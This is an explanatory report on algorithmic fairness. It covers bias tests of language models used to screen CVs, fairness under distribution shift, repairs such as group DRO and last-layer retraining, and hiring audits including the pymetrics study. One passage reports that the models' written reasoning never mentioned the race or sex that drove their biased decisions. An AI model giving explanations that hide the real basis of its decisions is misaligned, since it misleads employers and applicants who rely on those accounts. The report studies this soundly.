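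The models were still biased when the CVs had no names. The researchers added one line to each anonymous CV saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, to indicate Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, to indicate white ones. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges.

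Reading the models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased, and found no mention of race or sex. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and the reasoning never mentioned either attribute. A recruiter reading these explanations would see plausible remarks about skills and experience.

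The researchers' correction to the models' internal activations worked on real CVs and with different employers, even though they had derived the race and gender directions from artificial texts. But the real CVs all came from information technology, and the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. The correction lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model, and changed average acceptance rates in unbiased settings by at most 1.8 points.

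Newer models do better in simple tests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 more than 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the candidate's name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, four showed no clear gap by race and nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

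These prompts named the firm, job title and location but included no description of the firm's culture and no instruction to be selective. Models that can reason before answering were tested with reasoning switched off. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a racial gap of 0.37 points in this test, which could be chance given that 14 models were compared. In the test by Karvonen and Marks, its gap was 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description. The CVs also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Nobody seems to have published a test as realistic as theirs on models released in 2026, so the good result for GPT-5.4-mini covers only short prompts.

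A test should also cover every answer the employer will use. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Each CV had male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. All five estimated higher pay for the men, by 1% to 3% on average, whereas most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews. Part of the gap came from wording, because the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". When only the name, title and pronouns differed, some models still gave men higher estimates.

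### Census records and drawn faces

Researchers who study methods rather than a particular product often use public data that already come in separate parts. US census surveys cover every state each year, so a researcher can train a model on one state's data from one year, then test it on the same state in another year or on another state in the same year. Chen and colleagues found that base rates changed more between years and inputs changed more between states, so the two tests examine different things. If a model stays fair in Texas from one year to the next, that is little evidence that it would stay fair in Ohio.

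The usual task in these tests, predicting who earns more than $50,000, also has a built-in shift. As wages rise with inflation, more people earn above that amount each year even if nobody is better off. Few organisations make decisions with such a model, so the results are mainly useful for comparing methods.

*Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test, using 100,000 images of faces in four styles: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. Developers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth, repeating the process until they have tested it on every style. At least three people labelled every image for characteristics such as age, sex and race.

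Lin and colleagues tried six methods designed to keep models fair in new settings. None came close to removing the gaps between groups when the models had to recognise elderly faces. The average gap in equalized odds was still 13 to 15 points between women and men, and about 15 to 18 points between Black people and everyone else.

Accuracy was again misleading on this benchmark. Six general methods for coping with new settings all classified age in the unseen style with 88% to 90% accuracy, but their F1 scores ranged from 4 to 46 out of 100. The F1 score is low when a model misses most true cases or when most of the cases it flags are wrong.

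These gaps show that methods designed to keep models fair in new settings can fail when the change is large. They can't be used to predict what will happen to a real product, because no hospital or employer will switch from photos to cartoons.

### Searching for the most damaging small shift

Outside datasets test a model only on the changes they contain. A worst-case audit estimates how large the gap could become under any small change in the inputs. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, developed one for models with yes-or-no outputs. They first showed that an ordinary measurement of the gap can be unstable even when the data has not shifted. When they trained a model once and repeatedly measured its gap on random samples of 1,000 people from the same dataset, the results varied widely on some datasets.

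In the simplest version of the audit, every person's inputs may move by at most a distance δ. Only people within δ of the decision threshold can then get a different answer. Suppose a lender approves 60% of both groups. In group A, 3% of applicants are refused but lie within δ of approval, and in group B, 5% are approved but lie within δ of refusal. The most damaging shift lifts the first set over the threshold and pushes the second set below it:

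worst-case gap = 0 + 3 + 5 = 8 points

The auditor repeats the calculation with the groups swapped and reports the larger result.

A more flexible version limits the average movement instead, so a few people may move far if most stay where they are. The algorithm ranks people by how much moving them would widen the gap per unit of distance, then moves those at the top of the list until the average reaches the limit. Members of small groups tend to come first because one changed decision alters the approval rate by 1 percentage point in a group of 100, but by only 0.1 percentage points in a group of 1,000.

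Ehyaei and colleagues also give a quick upper limit:

worst-case gap ≤ old gap + share of all people near the threshold / share of people in the smaller group

If 2% of all applicants are near the threshold, the gap can grow by at most 4 points when the groups are equal in size, and by at most 40 points when the smaller group is 5% of applicants. The second limit is so high because the formula allows for everyone near the threshold being in the smaller group. The full calculation uses each applicant's actual group and usually gives a lower figure, but a small group is still harder to protect.

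The researchers tested the audit 10,000 times. Each time, they drew 1,000 home-equity credit applications, trained a model on them and calculated the model's worst-case gap. This worst-case gap was usually larger than the model's gap on the full dataset, so a lender could use it as a cautious estimate when its test sample is small.

The guarantee covers only some kinds of change. The method keeps each group's size and base rate fixed, so the guarantee would not cover the vaccination campaign that cut one group's disease rate. It would cover a records system that stops recording some symptoms for everyone only if that counted as a small movement. The method also assumes that labels and group records are correct. The auditor has to choose δ and decide how to measure distance, for example whether €500 of income counts as much as a year of employment. A vendor could get a reassuring result by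 choosing a small δ, so the buyer should ask what real change it corresponds to.

### What no outside test can settle

Faulty labels, such as those that use cost to measure need, also make a test on outside data faulty. The test also cannot show gaps between groups that nobody recorded, so four of the five outside datasets in the X-ray study could not have revealed a racial gap. None of them includes people who were too poor or too far away to get an X-ray.

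Tests also cannot cover conditions that do not exist yet, such as next year's scanner or a new disease. Yang and colleagues argue that a developer's assurance that a model was fair when tested does not guarantee that it will be fair in a new setting. In 2024 they noted that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require outside validation of medical AI and relied on developers' own assessments.

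The results also do not show whether anyone will be better off. A model may find disease equally well in two groups, but that will not make their health equal if one group waits six months for treatment and the other two weeks. Data cannot determine how large a gap in error rates is acceptable, so someone has to decide whether missing 13% of cases in one group and 10% in another is tolerable.

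## Retraining or adjusting the model for the groups it fails

An owner who finds that a model's error rates differ between groups can collect new data and retrain the model, keep the model unchanged but stop using it for some decisions, or do something in between. The possible repairs depend mainly on the availability of group labels, which record the group each case belongs to. The table lists the repairs roughly from the largest intervention to the smallest.

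| Repair | Group labels for training cases | Group labels for held-out cases | Group of each person judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more data from the failing group | For the new cases | Yes | No |
| Rebalance or reweight groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Train for the worst group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infer the groups, then train for the worst | No | Usually | No |
| Remove group information | Yes | Yes | No |
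| Retrain only the last layer | No | Yes | No |
| Set separate thresholds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refer cases to a person | No | Yes | Only if the rule differs by group |

None of these repairs corrects a faulty label, such as cost used in place of need.

### Collecting and rebalancing data

New data from the failing group help most when the model has seen few such cases. They help less when they come from somewhere other than where the model will be used. Adding images from Australian and New Zealand skin cancer clinics still left a performance gap of about 11 points between age groups in Colombia. Collecting more data in the same proportions may not help, because it adds majority cases too. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues advise developers who care about the worst-off group to question the habit of simply collecting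 more data.

Rebalancing uses the data the developer already has. If a training set has 900 cases from group A and 100 from group B, the developer can count each case from B nine times (reweighting) or discard 800 cases from A at random (subsampling).

Discarding data, or subsampling, can stop a large network from combining a shortcut with memorisation. Idrissi and colleagues simulated data with one real input, one shortcut and 1,200 noise inputs. An ordinary model used the shortcut for most cases and the noise to memorise the exceptions, so it failed on new exceptions. After subsampling, the shortcut no longer predicted the label and the model used the real input. Reweighting also worked, but only if training stopped at the right moment. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling can help a simple linear classifier when extreme values are fairly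 common in the data.

Researchers test such methods mostly on a few public datasets. In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is a shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model must recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. In CivilComments, it must judge whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are the shortcut.

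### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models θ: [ max over groups g of the average loss of θ in g ]

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical algorithm for large networks. Each group has a weight q, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm measures the loss on some training cases and multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of its loss:

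new q for group g = q × exp(η × loss in g) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

The step size η controls how fast the weights move. The algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce the loss, with each group counting in proportion to its new weight. With two groups, equal starting weights, losses of 0.1 and 0.9 and a step size of 1:

First group: 0.5 × exp(0.1) = 0.553

Second group: 0.5 × exp(0.9) = 1.230

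New weights: 0.553 / 1.783 = 0.31 and 1.230 / 1.783 = 0.69

If the losses stayed the same, the next step would move the weights to 0.17 and 0.83. Once the model does better on the second group than on the first, the weights shift back toward the first. Developers normally use smaller steps. With the step size of 0.1 that Idrissi and colleagues used, the first update moves the weights only to 0.48 and 0.52. An earlier version of the algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

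At first the method did little for large networks, because they can memorise their training data. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group to improve, even though the model still fails on rare cases it hasn't seen. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this with strong regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. They either ended training early or raised the penalty on large weights in the network. The table shows results for the worst group in CelebA.

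| Training method | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Usual | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | Usual | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary | 1,000 times larger | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO | 1,000 times larger | 93.4% | 86.7% |

A regularized model has to get some training cases wrong. Ordinary training concentrates the errors in the rare group, because errors there barely raise the average loss, while group DRO spreads them across groups. On MultiNLI, a larger regularization penalty didn't help, but stopping training early did. On Waterbirds, group DRO gained 17 points even with the usual penalty.

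Small groups remain easier to memorise than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training cases in the group. On the Waterbirds dataset, setting C to 2 adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498 cases. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

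### Simpler methods and fewer labels

Group DRO has only a small lead over rebalancing. Across the four collections, Idrissi and colleagues measured an average worst-group accuracy of 80.5% for group DRO, 78.8% for subsampling, 78.4% for reweighting and 73.5% for ordinary training. Group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI. On the other three collections, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and subsampling trained seven times faster.

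Retraining only the last layer takes even less computation. A network's earlier layers turn an image or text into a list of features, and its last layer computes an answer from a weighted combination of them. With ordinary training, a network often learns features for both the real pattern and the shortcut, but its last layer relies too heavily on the shortcut. In deep feature reweighting (DFR), the developer freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer on held-out cases with equal numbers from every group.

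In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of the training and held-out sets and found that last-layer retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced. Some researchers had previously found that it helped even when the two sets were equally unbalanced. Methods that had seemed to need no balancing were balancing the groups indirectly. One of them, AFR, gives each held-out case a weight proportional to exp(−γ × p), where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct answer. With γ = 4, a case with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9, and the cases with low p come largely from the groups for which the shortcut gives wrong answers.

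Other methods infer the groups during training. "Just train twice" trains a model briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the cases the first model got wrong are repeated many times. GEORGE, which *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses for comparison, clusters cases by their features and runs group DRO on the clusters. Both can go wrong when the recorded outcomes contain errors, because a case with a wrongly recorded outcome also looks like a mistake by the model.

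*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists published worst-group results by the group labels each method needs, and adds its own method. The ProME method splits the training cases in half by how well the model's features fit the recorded label, and penalises differences in loss between the halves. It then refits the last layer of several saved versions of the model and keeps the best.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
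|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| XRM, then group DRO | None (inferred) | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Just train twice | Held-out, to choose a version | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| AFR | Held-out, to choose a version | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| DFR | Held-out, to fit and choose | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Held-out, to fit and choose | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
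| Group DRO | All training and held-out cases | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

DFR matches group DRO without any group labels for the training cases. But the figures come from different papers with different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, 13 points lower than in this table. Ordinary training scores 46.9% on CelebA in this table, 62.6% in Park's comparison and 79.7% in the one by Idrissi and colleagues.

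Part of that spread probably comes from how each team chose its final model. Idrissi and colleagues kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out cases. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training and 14.9 for group DRO, far more than the difference between the two methods. A team that can get group labels for only a few cases should therefore label held-out cases. XRM's results suggest that teams can sometimes use inferred groups to choose the final model instead.

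These results also come mostly from two older network designs and from tasks much tidier than a hospital's. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that group DRO reached 74.5% accuracy in the worst group and 78.9% overall on chest X-rays.

### When the failing group is tiny

The standard collections also make the task easier by giving developers a fair number of minority cases for tuning their methods. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) limited themselves on most tasks to 800 training images, with 8 from each minority group, and 200 validation images, with 2 from each. The table shows worst-group accuracy on three of their tasks, in the versions with two rare groups.

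| Task | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, with sex as the shortcut | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Smiling, with a watermark as the shortcut | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Tumour tissue, with the hospital's staining as the shortcut | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |

Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to models that had already learned the shortcut, and they reused training images for DFR because they had no spare data. Both choices probably made the methods look worse than they would with ample data, though a small clinic would have the same shortage. *ProME* measured how reusing training images affects last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, refitting gave 73.8% with the training images and 92.5% with held-out images. On CelebA, which has 1,387 blond men, the difference was under 2 points.

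If a group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is far too coarse for choosing between versions of a model. Some methods did better with inaccurate group labels than with correct ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to unreliable selection.

The method in the last column needs no group labels. It generates altered images that change the model's answer and asks an expert whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label. It had the best average accuracy across groups on six of nine tasks, but on another version of the tumour task it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The expert was another model, trained on balanced data, so the results depend on an expert who can judge minority cases well.

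Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the groups by clustering maps of the image areas behind each decision. This worked when the shortcut was a bright or dark background but gave no usable groups when the shortcut was sex. An employer or hospital worried about protected groups should not rely on software to identify them.

### Removing group information

Instead of changing how much each group counts, a developer can change what the model represents internally. Park and colleagues average the model's features for every combination of outcome and group. Differences between groups with the same outcome show the shortcut, and differences between outcomes within a group show the real pattern. Training then penalises reliance on the first and rewards reliance on the second. In a simplified mathematical model:

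worst-group error = Φ(s/2 − c/2)

Here s is the model's reliance on the shortcut, c is its reliance on the real pattern, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If s = 1 and c = 3, the error is Φ(−1), or 16%, in groups where the shortcut fails and Φ(−2), or 2%, in groups where it works. Removing the shortcut (s = 0) makes the error 6.7% for everyone. If the shortcut works for 90% of people, removing it raises the average error from 3.6% to 6.7%, unless training also strengthens the model's reliance on the real pattern.

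The method reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, compared with 89.0% for group DRO, and led by about a percentage point or less on two other datasets. Like group DRO, it needs group labels for all the training data.

The method compares people with the same outcome, so it can allow groups to have different base rates. Removing all group information does not allow this, and even partial removal worsened calibration in the chest X-ray tests by Parikh and colleagues. Karvonen and Marks got a similar effect in language models by editing the activations, without retraining.

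### Separate thresholds and human decisions

Organizations that buy a model often cannot retrain it, but they can change its decision threshold. Suppose a hospital uses the same threshold for everyone, and its model detects 90% of ill patients in group A and 70% in group B, while wrongly flagging 5% of healthy patients in both groups. The hospital then lowers the threshold for group B until the model detects 90% of ill patients in that group, but this raises the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged in group B to 15%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed illness is compared with a needless test.

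To satisfy equalized odds as well, the hospital would have to make decisions worse in A, for example by wrongly flagging 15% of healthy patients there too, unless the model gets better at recognising illness in B. The hospital must also know each patient's group at the time of the decision, and using that information may count as direct discrimination.

The smallest intervention leaves the model unchanged and gives its least certain cases to a person. Suppose the model is wrong about 20 of every 100 people in B, and 15 of those errors fall among the 30 cases where it is least certain. If a doctor decides those 30 cases and gets 6 wrong, the total falls from 20 errors to 11. But if the model's certainty is unrelated to its errors in B, those 30 cases contain only about 6 of the errors, and the total stays at about 20. So the owner has to check, on labelled cases from B, that the model makes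 more errors where it is less certain.

Staff should decide before they see the model's answer, because people in the University of Washington experiment closely followed biased recommendations. Referral also takes time, so if most referred cases come from B, its members face a different disadvantage because they wait longer.

### Repairs built for a changing population

Group DRO protects against changes in the mix of training groups. If error rates in those groups range from 5% to 12%, the overall rate cannot exceed 12%, whatever the mix. A new scanner can push the rate above 12% because it changes the error rates within the groups.

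Taturyan and colleagues designed a method for changes in group sizes that also holds the overall selection rate near a chosen target. It trains many versions of a simple model, each on a different mix of groups, and combines them. Suppose one version selects 80% of A and 40% of B, and another selects 50% of A and 70% of B. Giving the first a weight of one third and the second two thirds yields:

Group A: 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%

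Group B: 1/3 × 40% + 2/3 × 70% = 60%

The overall rate is then 60% whatever the mix. Taturyan and colleagues trained such a model on Californian census data and tested it in 11 other states, which differed from California in more than racial mix. Its selection rate varied, but it stayed closer to the target in every state than the rates of the competing methods, and its accuracy was similar or better overall. On an older census dataset, it lost more accuracy than the competing methods did in reaching a small demographic parity gap.

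Repairs have done worse when the data differed more from what they were designed for. This happened with the six methods tried on drawn faces and with the adjusted intensive-care model in heart units. Asiaee and Aryan's correction for changed base rates also fails if the records have changed but the disease has not.

Mathematical guarantees don't remove this problem. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) describes upper limits on the fairness gap in a new setting, but like Chen and colleagues' limits, these depend on how much the data change. The method in Li and Zhang's *FAIRM* (2024) looks for patterns that hold across several training environments, and they prove that it works if, among other conditions, those environments vary enough. They tested it on artificial data and handwritten digits, which is weak evidence of how well it would work on data about patients or job applicants.

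### Levelling down

Suppose a model that helps doctors diagnose a disease is 95% accurate for group A and 80% accurate for group B. The gap can close because the model becomes more accurate for group B or because it becomes less accurate for group A.

| Version | Group A | Group B | Gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 80% |
| Levelled down | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 80% |
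| Retrained | 93% | 88% | 5 points | 88% |

The second version has no gap, but it helps nobody, because it makes 15 more mistakes per 100 people in A and as many in B as before. Critics of equality as a goal call this levelling down. They argue that a rule which ranks the second version above the third no longer serves the people it was meant to protect. B's patients need correct diagnoses, and they don't benefit when A's patients are misdiagnosed as often as they are.

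Worst-group accuracy avoids that ranking because it places the third version first. It still scores the first two equally, so a team that uses it should break ties by average accuracy. The team should also publish both groups' rates before and after any repair.

The objection is weaker where places are limited. Suppose a care programme has 150 places, and 100 patients in each of groups A and B need one. A model gives 90 places to A and 60 to B. Giving 75 to each lowers the share of A's patients who get a place from 90% to 75%, but 15 more people in B get care. This redistributes care, so the argument that nobody benefits doesn't apply. A critic can still object if the 15 who lose out are sicker than the 15 who replace them.

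Defenders of equality also argue that equal treatment matters for its own sake in some decisions. A court that judges one group's risk carefully and another's carelessly wrongs the second group, even if judging everyone carelessly would not help that group. A ban on large gaps also gives the owner a reason to improve the model for B, which the owner may lack while the model works well for most customers. I expect few patients would accept such a ban in medical diagnosis, because those in A would bear extra errors until the model improved for B. If a tool mainly imposes penalties, the owner can stop using it on anyone until it works for B, which is better than adding errors for A.

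### When fairness costs accuracy

If the model simply predicts poorly for one group, more data from that group, or a new input such as a blood test, can reduce its errors there without adding any elsewhere. But removing a shortcut lowers average accuracy when the shortcut works for most people in the test set. In the best runs by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points.

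How a repair changes average accuracy depends on each group's share of the test set. Suppose it lowers accuracy in group A from 98% to 96% and raises it in group B from 68% to 84%. If B makes up 10% of people, average accuracy falls from 95% to 94.8%. If B makes up half, it rises from 83% to 90%. The average stays the same when B's share is about 11%. In Park's comparison, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.7 points on CelebA and barely changed it on a photo collection called MetaShift. It raised average accuracy by 4.7 points on Waterbirds, presumably because rare combinations make up a larger share of the Waterbirds test images.

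Some trade-offs between accuracy and equality remain even with unlimited data, because groups can differ in their base rates and a model may already make the best possible use of its inputs. The model's owner can then look for better inputs, accept the gap between groups and explain it, or decide how many extra mistakes to accept for equality and say who will bear them.

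## Commissioning and judging a fairness audit

A fairness audit is a structured examination of whether a system treats groups unequally. Either the system's owner or an outsider can run one, but when the owner does, outsiders have to take its word for the result. How much auditors find depends mainly on what they can access.

### Who audits and what they can see

| Auditor | Usual access | Main weakness |
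|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model, data and documents | Judges its own work |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract grants | The client pays and sets the scope |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | May lack the staff or skill to check |
| Academic researcher | Data that the owner agrees to share | The owner can refuse |
| Journalist or campaign group | Outputs, or public bodies' files obtained under freedom of information laws | Private companies rarely have to release files |

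An auditor who can see only a system's outputs can submit invented cases and compare the results. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes such a test of two recruitment platforms. The same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Generic CVs written by AI scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions left out obvious information. A campaign group can run such a test without anyone's permission, but the results don't show how real applicants from each group fare.

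An owner who keeps the model secret may still let an auditor send it real cases. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method for this. For each applicant, the auditor replaces the protected attributes and their known proxies with values from the favoured group, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the system again to get a new score. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it for a human reviewer. On census data, reviewing 5% of decisions this way found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership. That comparison favours the method, because Barach counts people as harmed only if their decision changes in this test. Like other paired tests, the method also misses any proxy the auditor did not list.

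Records of real decisions let an auditor calculate selection rates for each group and, if the records include outcomes, error rates too. To explain a gap between groups, the auditor usually also needs the model, including its inputs, label and training data. With these, the auditor can also train alternatives and check whether a fairer model would have performed equally well.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites an argument by Casper and colleagues that auditors with full access to the model still need "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation of how an organisation developed the system and how its staff use it.

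### The four-fifths rule

US guidelines from 1978 include a simple test for adverse impact, which means a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The auditor compares each group with the group that has the highest rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 fails the test, hence the name "four-fifths rule". The rule is a looser version of demographic parity, so it does not measure whether the people selected would do the job well.

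Small numbers can produce a low ratio by chance, so auditors add a significance test. For selection rates s₁ and s₂ among n₁ and n₂ applicants, with p for the selection rate of both groups together:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the usual 95% level. Suppose an employer selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.67:

100 applicants in each group: z = 0.20 / 0.071 = 2.8

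30 applicants in each group: z = 0.20 / 0.129 = 1.5

Only the first case counts as adverse impact, because the usual standard requires both a low ratio and a statistically significant difference. As in the police facial recognition test, a small sample makes passing easier.

Failing the test can start an investigation, but it does not prove that the employer broke the law. The employer can still try to show that the job requires the procedure. EU law sets no equivalent threshold, though auditors there often use 0.8.

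### How pooling hides disparities

The guidelines apply the test to each job separately. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Second job | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |

Both jobs fail badly, one against A and the other against B, but the pooled figures look perfect.

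Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any individual job. Suppose one job selects 80% of applicants from each group and another selects 20%. If four-fifths of group A apply for the first job and four-fifths of group B apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 68% for A and 32% for B. The ratio between them is 0.47, even though each job selects both groups at the same rate.

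### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of hiring algorithms in real use, found that pooling had hidden widespread adverse impact. It used data from pymetrics, which screened applicants for large employers. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

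Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The label was therefore a record of whom the employer had already hired. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues think employers very probably rejected the other 41.8% without looking at their applications.

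The researchers first pooled all the applications and then tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions analysed | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
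| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every group passes the test when all positions are pooled, but 82 of the 772 positions analysed had adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 26% of all the applications Black applicants submitted. If those applications had succeeded at the rate of the most-selected group, 11,513 more would have led to a recommendation, so the average gap in these positions was about 29 percentage points. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications; 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions.

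To explain the pooled result, Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. Such reversals seem to have been rare, since only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling mostly diluted large gaps in some positions with small or no gaps in many others.

Some of the 82 positions could be false alarms. To limit these, the researchers applied a statistical correction for testing many positions, which lowered the count from 136 to 82. The significance test is still slightly too lenient, because it compares each group with whichever group happened to have the highest rate. This leniency cannot explain much of the result, because Hispanic applicants were about as numerous as Black applicants, yet only six positions showed adverse impact on them.

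The results for Black women look even worse, with 43.8% of their applications going to positions that had adverse impact on them. Part of that increase is arithmetic. Dividing applicants by both race and sex produces more, smaller groups, so the highest selection rate tends to rise, and the auditor compares every other group's rate with it.

These gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why these efforts failed to prevent the gaps. A likely reason is distribution shift. The company could check a new model only on people it already had data for, but each position then attracted its own mix of applicants.

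Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis that found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could review the new paper for 30 days and begin repairs but could not veto the findings. The paper includes no reply from the company and no mention of repairs.

About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers therefore had to leave out positions with too few applicants whose race was known, and they expect that this made them undercount adverse impact. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

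The study covers only one vendor, whose method differs from CV screening, and the data end in 2022. It also has no data on who would have done the job well, so it shows unequal selection but not whether the models rejected more good candidates from one group than from another.

### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor, its models may reject the same person everywhere. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%:

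0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 = 3.1%

Bommasani and colleagues made a more exact calculation using each position's own rejection rate, and the observed figure was still significantly higher than the calculated one. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation from any of them, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

Part of the reason is that applicants did not get a fresh test each time. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so someone who applied to a second one had to get the same score.

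Strong applicants should do well everywhere and weak ones badly, so we should expect some agreement between employers. The researchers compared their data with an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists made the invented applicants equally appealing. With no differences in quality to agree on, employers' decisions would look independent even if they all judged quality in the same way.

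A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected people were suitable for some jobs. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results. But people do not apply for every kind of job. When the simulation limited them to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed only ten if the decisions had been independent.

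No single employer can detect this problem in its own records, because only the vendor, or someone with access to the vendor's data, can link one person's applications across companies.

### Auditing a whole hiring process

Galdón-Clavell audited Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. The data contain about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. An analyst at the agency turns each employer's requirements into search terms, enters them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, reviews the profiles it returns, and sends a shortlist to the employer. The audit followed candidates through seven stages, from the arrival of the vacancy to the employer's choice.

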